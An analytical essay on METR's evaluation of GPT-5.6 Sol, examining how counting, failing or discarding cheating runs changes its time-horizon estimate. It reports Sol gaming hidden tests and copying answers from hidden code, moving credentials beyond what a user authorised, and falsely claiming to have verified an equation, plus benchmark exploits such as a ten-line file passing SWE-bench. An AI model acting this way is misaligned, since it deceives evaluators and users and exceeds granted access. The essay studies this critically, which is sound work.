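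In the invented data, counting all seven cheating runs as failures gives a horizon of 10.4 hours. If two of those seven were really honest successes, the model would pass 10 of its 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, and its horizon would be 16 hours. If the seven labels were right but two of the eight accepted passes were undetected cheating, it would pass 6 of 20, and its horizon would be 7.4 hours. Two labelling mistakes in 20 runs therefore raise the estimate by about half or lower it by a bit less than a third. These errors are sizeable, but much smaller than the fivefold difference that re-scoring two runs made when cheating counted as success, because the curve here still crosses 50% at or below 16 hours, where there is data to constrain it.

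The example changes two runs at a time, but real mistakes may affect more runs at once, because a reviewer's decision about one exploit effectively applies to every run that used it. If a model solves a task by the same disputed method in all six runs, one decision changes its record on that task from six failures to six passes. A few such decisions on long tasks could change the time horizon substantially.

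The two Sol cases that METR described are clearly cheating. If most of the other cheating runs were like these, runs wrongly flagged as cheating can explain only a small part of the gap between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. Missed cheating can't explain any of the gap, since finding more would normally lower the 11.3-hour estimate. Most of the gap would then depend on q.

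## Counting cheating runs as successes gives more than 270 hours

Counting Sol's cheating runs as successes raises METR's estimate of its 50% time horizon to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, one of the 2025 paper's main authors recalled that the original trend pointed to a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) in 2030. Taken at face value, this estimate would mean Sol passed that mark about four years early. It would also put Sol more than four doublings ahead of GPT-5.4, which had a reported horizon of 13 hours under the same treatment less than four months earlier. METR's trend implies about one doubling in that time.

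Nobody seems to have defended the 270-hour figure. Transformer compared the estimates to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, and quoted no one who thought the higher estimate was right. There are still good arguments for counting cheating runs as successes, and a few writers have made parts of them.

### The case for accepting exploits

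An evaluator who accepts the scoring program's result doesn't have to decide what counts as cheating, which can be hard to judge. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, researchers audited 1,300 runs with the help of a language model that gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest engineering scores about 0. A first suspicious step, such as reading a solution file, scores about 0.3, and submitted work that deliberately bypasses the checking program scores at least 0.85. Turning these scores into a pass or fail requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change a model's results.

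Many cases of cheating are easier to judge. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems that agents can easily cheat on, found that a language model was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and both examples that METR published from Sol's runs look unambiguous. Counting cheating runs as successes may also have required METR to judge which runs involved cheating. If it counted every cheating attempt, including those that the scoring program had failed, its reviewers had to identify the cheating first.

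Exploits also count as successes on a benchmark when nobody audits the runs. The developer jumploops had a score of 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before noticing that Sol had started to cheat. Someone comparing Sol's results on METR's tasks with scores from unaudited benchmarks could reasonably want exploits counted as successes in both.

A more interesting argument is that finding an exploit takes skill. Sol had to work out how a hidden test suite ran and write code that revealed useful information about it through intermediate submissions. In a newsletter post on AI agents, Floyd argues that gaming an evaluation looks like failure below a certain level of capability and like success above it. On this view, Sol's successful exploits are evidence of capability, although Floyd's own point is that such a score no longer measures what it was meant to measure. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling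 Down*, a reply to METR's report, describes the behaviour as a sixty-year-old failure.

The argument from risk is stronger. An intruder can still get in by using a bug that the software's author overlooked, so anyone worried about what a model could do when rules don't bind it has reason to look at its exploits. Sol has got round restrictions in ordinary work too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, reproduces an example from OpenAI's safety documentation in which a remote job couldn't read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied access tokens to the remote one and relaunched the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not authorised it to find and move credentials. Mowshowitz warns that a sufficiently overeager model that gets round restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal could cause "unlimited trouble". This risk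 is a reason to take exploits seriously, but it doesn't support any particular time horizon.

Finally, counting cheating runs as successes sets an upper limit on honest ability, because it assumes that every cheating run would have succeeded without the cheating (q = 1). METR reports only that this limit is above 270 hours, so it doesn't rule out an honest horizon of 20, 200 or even 300 hours.

### When a long task has a short answer

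The argument from skill might justify giving Sol credit for its exploits, but not measuring that credit in hours of human work. A task's length is the time people need to complete it the way its author intended, and a shortcut can take far less time.

Suppose skilled people need 20 hours to repair a complicated program, but the task's author has left a finished repair in the project's version history, the record of earlier changes to the code. A model finds the repair, copies it and passes in ten minutes. METR's formula treats this as a pass on a 20-hour task, which is 120 times as long as the model took. If the contractors had used the same shortcut, METR would have listed the task as a ten-minute one.

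Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent whose score suddenly jumped on one coding benchmark but not on others. The agent had searched for the reference solution in old version history left in the task files. This looks much like what Sol did when it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

METR's January note describes the time horizon in terms of the human labour a model can replace. In the version-history example, the task's author had already done the 20 hours of labour, and the model replaced only ten minutes of searching.

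Exploits also undermine the assumption behind the fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of a task for AI models rises roughly with the logarithm of human working time, apart from a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. That relationship makes it reasonable to predict success from task length. There is no reason to expect exploits to follow it, since a leftover answer file is as easy to read in a 20-hour task as in a 20-minute one.

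Other exploits would take a person longer. Devising a way to leak hidden tests through intermediate submissions might take hours, and the person would still have to write a program that passes them. METR could in principle time people on the exploits and use those times as the task lengths for cheating runs, but it reports no such times. Exploits also vary greatly in the skill they require. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts that include both skipping a verification step and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

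Even a clever exploit can show a different skill from the one a task is meant to test. julienp describes a programming puzzle in which the model had to find a three-character string that appears more than eight times in the digits of 8 to the power 2,888. The model submitted a custom string object that reported a false length, and this passed the check. The exploit requires some knowledge of Python, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle, which a short program can do by trying all thousand three-digit combinations.

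Security tests, where breaking in is the intended solution, give more direct evidence of how good Sol is at finding exploits. Mowshowitz's account of the OpenAI document includes results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, which judged Sol's offensive abilities to be equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts on a set of long attack scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own tests on widely used, hardened software, Sol failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity in a standard configuration. OpenAI's tests did show clear progress over GPT-5.5 in several areas, but none of this suggests a sudden jump to tasks that take experts weeks.

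The risk argument has a similar limit, because an exploit matters outside the test only if it achieves something there. Copying the access tokens did achieve something, because Sol's job gained credentials that the user had not granted it. In another of OpenAI's examples, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. The script only assigned the known answer. A careless reader might accept the claim, but the calculation would still not have been done. METR's example of the extracted source code is more like the false claim than the copied tokens, so 270 hours is a poor guide to how much harmful work Sol could complete if it ignored the rules.

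OpenAI also found that this kind of behaviour is uncommon in ordinary use, though Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 does. Transformer puts the rate of actions that a user would strongly object to at about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) accounts for exploits better by reporting how often an agent hacks its environment separately from how often it succeeds when it doesn't hack. Readers can then distinguish a model that did the work from one that found a way around it, even if both have the same combined score.

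### How bugs in the tests affect the figure

The 270-hour figure also depends on how many tasks happen to have a weakness that Sol can exploit. A simple model shows how strongly. Suppose a share e of the tasks at every length have such a weakness, and the AI model always uses it and passes. On the remaining tasks it works honestly, with a success rate p that follows METR's usual curve. Its overall pass rate is then

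e + (1 − e)p

Let h be the honest 50% horizon and β the slope of the honest curve. Setting the overall pass rate to one half and solving for the task length gives

h / (1 − 2e)^(1/β)

For an honest horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1, the results are:

| Share of tasks with an exploitable weakness | Task length at which the overall pass rate is 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours |
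| 40% | 50 hours |
| 45% | 100 hours |
| 48% | 250 hours |
| 50% or more | None: the pass rate never falls below half |

METR's method would give somewhat different numbers, because it would fit its usual curve to pass rates that no longer follow that curve. But the model's ability without cheating is the same in every row. If the test builders fixed enough tasks to reduce the share with a weakness from 48% to 40%, the horizon would fall from 250 hours to 50 without any change in the model.

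A program with no ability to solve a benchmark's tasks can still get a perfect score. According to learnagentic, a team at UC Berkeley reported in April 2026 that its scanning agent had reached near-perfect scores on eight leading agent benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. A ten-line file passed all 500 problems on one of them, SWE-bench Verified. If a similar trick worked on every task in METR's suite and METR counted those runs as successes, the formula would give an unlimited time horizon.

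METR repairs its tasks, as it did when it prepared TH1.1. If a repair makes a model honestly attempt a task it used to cheat on, the pass rate on that task can only rise or stay the same under the standard rule, which counted the cheating runs as failures, whereas it can only fall or stay the same if those runs had counted as successes. With no exploitable weaknesses left, both rules would give the same horizon.

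Test builders may never remove every exploit. Poolside found its version-history problem easy to fix, but then discovered further layers of reward hacking and concluded that patching benchmarks could not solve the deepest ones. It saw similar hacks in other developers' models. Counting exploits as successes would therefore probably keep inflating time horizons even on a carefully maintained suite, and the amount of inflation would change with every repair.

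### Why METR gave only a lower limit

METR says that the estimate "jumps beyond 270hrs" but doesn't explain why it gives no exact number. The likely reason is that the curve crosses 50% so far past the longest task that an exact number would mean very little. The invented data from earlier show the problem. The model passes 18 of 20 runs on one-hour tasks, and counting its seven cheating runs as successes gives 15 passes in 20 on 16-hour tasks. Changing that last number by up to three has these effects:

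| Passes on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 91 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 256 hours |
| 16 of 20 | About 1,830 hours |
| 17 of 20 | More than 500,000 hours |
| 18 of 20 | None: the curve is flat |

Two extra passes raise the horizon from six working weeks to more than 250 years of full-time work, and with a third there is no horizon. METR's real data include more task lengths, so the estimate would be less volatile. Still, if the curve were flat in enough of the resampled datasets, the confidence interval would have no upper limit.

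"More than 270 hours" is a lower bound on the point estimate. It doesn't mean METR is confident that Sol's horizon is at least that long. In the table, one fewer pass lowers the horizon from 256 hours to 91, and a different sample of tasks could lower Sol's in the same way.

The figure is more informative about results on the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. The slopes are unpublished, but plausible values allow a rough estimate of the pass rates. With a horizon of 270 hours and a fairly flat slope of 0.2 to 0.6, the predicted pass rate at 30 hours is 61% to 79%. With the standard estimate of 11.3 hours and a slope of 0.6 to 1, it is 27% to 36%. The difference suggests that Sol cheated in about a quarter to a half of its runs on tasks of that length. If that is roughly right, many of METR's longest tasks had weaknesses, and Sol was good at finding them.

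## Discarding cheating runs gives 71 hours

When Sol copied an answer from hidden source code, METR learned that Sol could find the code, but not whether it could have worked out the answer itself. Discarding the run and relying on the others seems to avoid guessing either way. When METR discards these runs, it gets a 50% time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

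Discarding cheating runs makes sense for measuring honest ability, because it separates what a model can do from how often it cheats. Unlike the standard estimate, the 71-hour estimate would stay about the same if better instructions made Sol cheat less, as long as the cheating runs were no harder or easier than the rest.

Discarding cheating runs also has a statistical justification. METR's curve predicts success from task length, and for a cheating run METR knows the length but not the honest result. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) reviews complete-case analysis, the practice of dropping incomplete records. For most regression models, including logistic ones like METR's, this causes no bias if the chance that a record is complete doesn't depend on the outcome after accounting for the model's other variables. METR's only other variable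 is task length, so discarding could still give the right curve even if Sol cheated in 5% of its short runs and 60% of its long ones.

### What "missing at random" means

Whether discarding cheating runs works depends on why the honest results are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst can ignore the reason. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which means that, given the data the analyst can see, the pattern of gaps that occurred would be equally likely whatever the missing values were. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) quotes Rubin's definition and restates it in modern notation.

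*1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, illustrates the idea with a weighing scale. If the scale's battery runs out, the lost weights are missing completely at random, because every object had the same chance of going unweighed. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows which surface each object was on, the weights are missing at random, because the chance is the same for all objects on the same surface. If it fails more often for heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random. The chance that a weight is missing then depends on the weight itself, and the average of the recorded weights is too low.

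"At random" therefore doesn't mean that the gaps are spread evenly. For Sol, the condition within a single task is

P(cheats | would pass honestly) = P(cheats | would fail honestly)

By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to

P(would pass honestly | cheats) = P(would pass honestly | doesn't cheat)

The left side of the second equation is q for that task, the share of cheating runs that would have succeeded without cheating. The right side is the success rate of the honest runs. Discarding the cheating runs is therefore sound only if, without cheating, they would have succeeded as often as the honest ones.

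METR can't check this from the runs alone. *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data*, from the same textbook, explains that no test can tell data missing at random from data missing not at random, because the test would need the missing values. Even a complete public record of Sol's scores would be consistent with any q from zero to one.

The theory also assumes that each missing value exists but wasn't observed. The textbook's counterexample is quality of life in a trial where some patients die, since those patients have none to record. The result Sol would have gotten without cheating is a less extreme case, but it is well defined only if we specify why Sol wouldn't have cheated. METR might have fixed the bug, or the prompt might have forbidden the exploit, and Sol might have performed differently in each case.

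### How the remaining runs can mislead

Suppose a model working honestly would pass 18 of 20 runs on one-hour tasks and 10 of 20 on 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. It cheats in six of the 16-hour runs, and METR discards them. The estimate then depends on which six they were:

| 16-hour runs in which the model cheats | Honest passes | Honest failures | Pass rate | Horizon after discarding |
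|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six it would have failed | 10 | 4 | 71% | 116 hours |
| Three it would have passed, three it would have failed | 7 | 7 | 50% | 16 hours |
| Six it would have passed | 4 | 10 | 29% | 7 hours |

If a model cheats when it is stuck, as in the top row, discarding its cheating runs removes most of its failures and makes it look stronger than it is. If it takes shortcuts on work it could have done anyway, as in the bottom row, discarding those runs removes successes and makes it look weaker than it is.

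The error in the pass rate equals the share of runs discarded, multiplied by the difference between the honest runs' pass rate and q. In the top row, the pass rate is 0.3 × (71% − 0%), or 21 percentage points, too high. In the bottom row, it is 0.3 × (29% − 100%), or 21 points too low. The errors in the horizon differ much more in size. The top row's estimate is about seven times the true value, whereas the bottom row's is a little under half, because extra passes on long tasks flatten the curve.

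The error depends on q as well as on the amount of cheating, so METR couldn't set a cheating rate below which discarding runs is safe in general. *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, another part of van Buuren's textbook, quotes the statistician Vach, who called the belief in such a threshold for missing data "rather stupid".

Logistic regression does have one special protection. According to *2.7 When not to use multiple imputation*, if the chance of a gap depends only on the outcome and not on the predictor (here, task length), the slope still comes out right and only the intercept is wrong. But a time horizon depends on both. Suppose a model cheats in a share c₀ of the runs it would fail and a share c₁ of the runs it would pass, at every task length. Discarding multiplies its odds of passing by (1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀), and so multiplies its horizon by

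((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀))^(1/β)

In the top row of the table, c₀ is 0.6 and c₁ is zero on the 16-hour tasks. If the model cheated at the same rates on one-hour tasks, its odds of passing would be 2.5 times too high at both lengths. The slope would stay at its true value of 0.79, and the horizon would be 3.2 times too long, at 51 hours. The table gives 116 hours because that model cheats only on the long tasks, which flattens the curve as well as raising it. Sol may be closer to this worse case, since the tasks METR reports losing were long.

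### Patients who stop taking the drug

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients in a trial stop taking their medicine. They might leave those patients out to find out what the drug does for people who take it. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* discusses the Coronary Drug Project, which tested clofibrate, a drug that alters blood fats, on people who had survived a heart attack. In the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the patients who took at least 80% of their medication died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took less.

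In the placebo group, which received no clofibrate, 19.4% of patients died, barely more than the 18.2% in the clofibrate group as a whole. If the drug had caused the whole difference between patients who kept taking it and those who didn't, roughly a quarter of the placebo group should have died. Much of that difference must have come from the patients, because those who kept taking their pills were at lower risk to begin with. Sol's honest runs could likewise be the ones that were going well.

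Trial statisticians often respond by keeping every patient in the analysis, which is called intention to treat. ICH, the international body that harmonises guidelines for testing medicines, describes it as following and analysing patients whether or not they comply. This principle supports keeping Sol's cheating runs in the data, but it doesn't determine how to score them.

ICH also distinguishes missing values, as when a patient leaves the study, from events that change what a measurement means, as when a patient takes a rescue medication. Cheating is more like the rescue medication, because METR has a score for the run but it is unclear what the score shows. Under the ICH guidance, which the FDA also publishes, researchers facing such events should decide exactly what they want to know and choose the analysis to match. Someone who wants to know what Sol could do without cheating would need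 to estimate q, and discarding the cheating runs is one rather crude way to do that.

### The long tasks that dropped out

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no runs on some long tasks. This method also requires assuming that Sol would have found those tasks about as hard as the other tasks of similar length.

This could be wrong even if cheating was unrelated to success on every other task. A task with an elaborate hidden test suite might offer more to exploit and also be harder to pass honestly, but a carelessly built task might be easy both to exploit and to solve. METR hasn't said which tasks it lost, so outsiders can't judge which case is more likely.

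A few long tasks can change a horizon estimate a lot. In March 2026 METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 tasks whose details are public, including all five eight-hour tasks from RE-Bench. The estimate fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on RE-Bench. If Sol would have failed most of the tasks it lost to discarded runs, leaving them out made its estimated horizon too long.

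Losing the tasks also makes the curve flatter than under the standard treatment, which counts cheating runs as failures. Under that treatment, a long task with only cheating runs has a pass rate of zero, which pulls down the far end of the curve. Without those zeros, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 71 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

With fewer long tasks in the fit, the short ones also have more influence on the slope. METR found that this influence was already large for Opus 4.6, even with every long task included. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes and left the rest alone, the curve became steeper and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

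### Why the interval reaches 11,400 hours

The top of the interval for discarding is about 880 times the bottom, compared with eight times for the standard treatment. The invented data from earlier show how this can happen. The model passes 18 of 20 one-hour runs, and its 16-hour runs consist of 8 honest passes, 5 honest failures and 7 cheating runs. If METR repeated the test, the number of passes on the 16-hour tasks would vary by chance. The ranges below would contain that number about 96% of the time, with the one-hour results held fixed:

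| Results on 16-hour tasks | Range of passes | Range of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 (cheating runs count as failures) | 4 to 12 | 5.5 to 30 hours |
| 8 of 13 (cheating runs discarded) | 5 to 11 | 10 to about 236,000 hours |
| 12 of 20 (a similar pass rate with no runs lost) | 8 to 16 | 10 to about 1,830 hours |

When the cheating runs count as failures, the curve crosses 50% close to the 16-hour tasks, and chance doesn't move the crossing very far. Discarding those runs raises the pass rate, and a lucky set of results can then leave the curve almost flat. The bottom row shows that the higher pass rate would widen the range considerably even if METR still had all 20 runs. Having only 13 widens it much further.

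Losing all the tasks of a given length can be worse still. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, 75% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks. All three points fit a single curve with a horizon of 16 hours. With 20 runs at one hour and 20 at 16 hours, the same kind of chance variation in the longer runs gives horizons from 7 to 91 hours. If the model cheated in every 16-hour run, METR would have to extrapolate from the one-hour and four-hour tasks, which are so close in length that chance variation could greatly change the estimated horizon. The range would then start below 5 hours and have no upper limit, because 18 passes in 20 on the four-hour tasks would match the 90% pass rate on one-hour tasks and make the curve flat.

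METR saw the reverse effect when it added long tasks to its suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. With cheating runs discarded, Sol's upper limit is about 160 times the estimate.

METR's resampling method probably adds to this. It draws whole task families at random, so when few long tasks remain, some resampled datasets will include hardly any that Sol failed. Those datasets give nearly flat curves and very long horizons. The 11,400-hour figure is so high mainly because the remaining data barely limit the curve from above, and it isn't evidence that Sol could handle a project that takes a person more than five years.

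METR discards the cheating runs in every resampled dataset, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that discarding them is a mistake. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the whole interval would be too high, and its horizon without cheating could well be less than the lower limit of 13 hours. So even though that limit is above the standard estimate of 11.3 hours, it doesn't show that the standard estimate is too low.

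### Why 71 hours is not a compromise

Discarding the cheating runs assumes a different q for each task, equal to the pass rate of the honest runs that remain on that task. The resulting estimate of 71 hours lies between the other two, but it doesn't reflect a middle position on q, which would be to assume that half of the cheating runs would have succeeded.

That can be an extreme assumption. Nguyen and Fithian found that an earlier model's runs at a task usually all passed or all failed. If Sol's honest runs are similar, discarding will usually set q to zero or one on a task. For example, if Sol cheated in five of its six runs at a task, discarding gives it a success rate of 100% there if it honestly passed the sixth and 0% if it failed. METR's published formula weights each task by the size of its family rather than by its number of runs, so unless METR adjusted the weights for Sol, this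 single honest run counts as much as six would.

The middle estimate is no more reliable than the other two. If Sol cheated only when it would otherwise have failed, the standard treatment gives the right pass rates and discarding inflates them. If Sol would have passed every run in which it cheated, those runs should count as successes, and discarding them makes the pass rates too low. Discarding is also the only treatment that removes whole tasks from the fit.

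For data that may be missing not at random, van Buuren's textbook recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or trying several assumptions to see how much the result changes. If some children refuse to be weighed, for example, researchers might measure their waists instead. METR could similarly look at how far Sol had got with each task before it cheated. It could also refit the curve with q set to a quarter, a half and three quarters, which would keep every long task in the data and show how much the horizon depends on q.

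## METR's decision to endorse none of the three

METR reported a 50% time horizon for each treatment of Sol's cheating runs, but wrote that it considered none of the three estimates "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

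### Why METR gave no headline figure

METR endorses none of the three estimates, mainly because the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Of the two higher estimates, one also lies far beyond the range of the suite, and the other lacks data from several informative long tasks.

Sol is unusual because changing the scoring rule moves its estimate outside its own confidence interval. A wide interval alone would not have been reason enough to withhold endorsement, since METR put Claude Opus 4.6 on its public chart with a wider one. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the Opus 4.6 interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was more than 12 times the bottom. For Sol under the standard rule, the top is eight times the bottom.

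The best argument for giving no number is that any headline figure would imply knowledge METR didn't have. To measure what the model can do without cheating, METR would have to estimate how many of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly. Even a cautious "at least 11 hours", like the "at least 16 hours" METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, would require assuming that METR had found nearly all the cheating.

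People also tend to repeat numbers without their caveats. Transformer called METR's graph "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI capabilities, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted it. Depending on the scoring rule, a point for Sol on the graph would have suggested either ordinary progress or a sudden leap.

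METR doesn't say why it published three estimates it doesn't endorse. The clearest benefit is showing readers how much the scoring rule matters. With only the 11.3-hour estimate, Sol would have looked like an ordinary model, and with no estimates, nobody outside METR could have judged how badly the cheating disrupted the test.

One reasonable objection is that METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol, and an evaluator that withholds its endorsement when a result looks strange has more room to pick the results it likes. Withholding endorsement also didn't stop people from ranking the model. The Decoder compared Sol with Mythos Preview under the subheading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads", though the article acknowledged that Sol might be far above the 16-hour mark. METR could have called 11.3 hours Sol's score under the standard rule and said separately that the model's honest ability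 was unknown. Its actual wording is close to that, and the difference matters mostly for the chart.

### Sol's absence from the chart and the November update

By early September 2026, about eight weeks after Sol's general release, METR had not added it to the public chart. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, but did not list Sol. Because GPT-5.5 had no time horizon, GPT-5.4 was the closest earlier OpenAI model with which METR could compare Sol.

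On 20 November METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a refreshed chart and a suite that includes much longer tasks. According to Faisal's summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no horizon for Sol and doesn't mention how METR scored cheating runs.

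How METR treated cheating also affects how the new results should be read. If METR kept its standard rule, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week and Sol's 11.3 hours treat cheating the same way, although the tasks are different. If it discarded cheating runs or used tasks that are harder to exploit, part of the apparent progress since June could come from the change in method.

### What METR concluded about Sol

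METR focused on capability because it thinks limited capability does more than alignment to reduce the risk that current models cause a catastrophic loss of control. A model that can't carry out a large, complicated plan is less dangerous even if it is misaligned. Because METR failed to measure Sol's capability, it used the trend and OpenAI's scores to fill the gap in the main argument for Sol's safety.

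METR inferred from these that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also believed that Sol didn't meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks. A model meets that threshold if it can do AI research without people or if it speeds up progress between generations of models about fivefold. It meets the lower threshold, High, if its effect is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

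OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, classifies Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in self-improvement. The self-improvement rating is a stronger claim than METR's, which ruled out only Critical. A model could be as useful as a good research engineer and still fall well short of automating research, so METR's statement supports only part of OpenAI's classification.

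METR's conclusion about automated research is also better supported than its conclusion about Sol's rank. Research involves choosing problems and judging results, which METR's automatically scored tasks mostly don't test. Even a true 71-hour horizon on those tasks would therefore not have shown that Sol could run a research programme. In the November update, METR asked newer models to design evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5's came close. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam used the companies' own data to calculate time horizons on real-world tasks. At an 80% success rate, he got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI.

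### Whether the trend could miss a jump

METR's trend of one doubling about every 131 days would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to about 24 hours by late June. Starting instead from GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours in March gives about 10 hours. The three estimates for Sol compare with those projections as follows:

| Estimate for Sol | Compared with 24 hours (from Opus 4.6) | Compared with 10 hours (from GPT-5.4) |
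|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | About 5 months behind | Less than a month ahead |
| 71 hours | About 7 months ahead | About 12 months ahead |
| 270 hours | About 15 months ahead | About 20 months ahead |

Models sometimes beat the trend. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

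At the usual rate, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by Opus 4.6's release. Opus 4.6 was therefore about three months ahead of the trend, though the interval is so wide that some of that lead could be chance. A similar jump from Opus 4.6's level would have given Sol a horizon of about 40 hours. An estimate of 71 hours requires a lead roughly twice as large, and 270 hours requires one about five times as large.

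The trend could also have been speeding up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. If time horizons had also been growing at twice their usual rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have become 48 by late June. The 71-hour estimate would then be only about five weeks ahead of that faster trend.

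METR couldn't have relied on that finding in June, and it concerns a different company. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is only a little shorter than 131 days. GPT-6 Astra's result is more direct evidence. If a later and stronger OpenAI model could handle tasks of about 40 hours in November, Sol probably didn't have a horizon of 71 hours in June, let alone 270 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it favours METR's conclusion.

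A reanalysis of METR's public data gives some reason to trust the trend more than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the completion times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between people, individual horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would put Sol's standard estimate anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours.

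Even a reliable doubling time doesn't show that a particular model is on the trend. It makes a horizon of 270 hours very unlikely and 71 hours somewhat unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether the horizon is 11, 25 or 40 hours. METR's conclusion doesn't depend on settling that. Mythos Preview already had an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval up to 55, so Sol could have a 30-hour horizon without being significantly beyond the state of the art.

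### How much OpenAI's scores add

METR doesn't name the benchmarks whose scores OpenAI shared or say whether anyone checked those runs for cheating. High scores help sell a model, so OpenAI had reason to want them, but it also had reason to want an outside evaluator to find no dangerous jump in capability.

Undetected cheating would usually raise a model's score, and it may have done so when jumploops got 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Sol. If OpenAI's scores were inflated in the same way and Sol still looked no better than its rivals, METR's conclusion would be stronger.

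More seriously, some benchmarks can no longer show a jump in capability. jumploops described Terminal-Bench 2 as saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly all of its tasks. A model that scores 94% can gain at most six more points, however capable it is.

The system card's medical results show how much the choice of test can matter. On the original HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to score its models, Sol scored 57.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. OpenAI believes scores on this version are close to the highest that noise in the grading allows. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians that OpenAI finds more informative, Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, a gain of nearly nine points that the original test didn't show. These results provide little evidence about software, but they show why METR's argument depends on which scores it received.

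The independent evidence on Sol's capability mostly supports METR's conclusion. Irregular found Sol at most slightly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. Hacking involves a lot of programming, so a model that was much better at software in general would probably have done better. The Terminal-Bench result adds little, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and some of the passes may have come from cheating.

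### The terms of the evaluation

METR tested Sol through OpenAI's API. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, along with updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot risk assessment.

Besides the non-disclosure agreement, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would look for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not rule on METR's conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or lead to any other change it considered problematic. METR defends the arrangement by saying that developers can share more technical detail if they know it won't spread.

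But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this itself and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If the benchmark scores were confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a less favourable central conclusion based on them. METR's account gives no reason to think OpenAI did this, but if it had, the public might not have found out.

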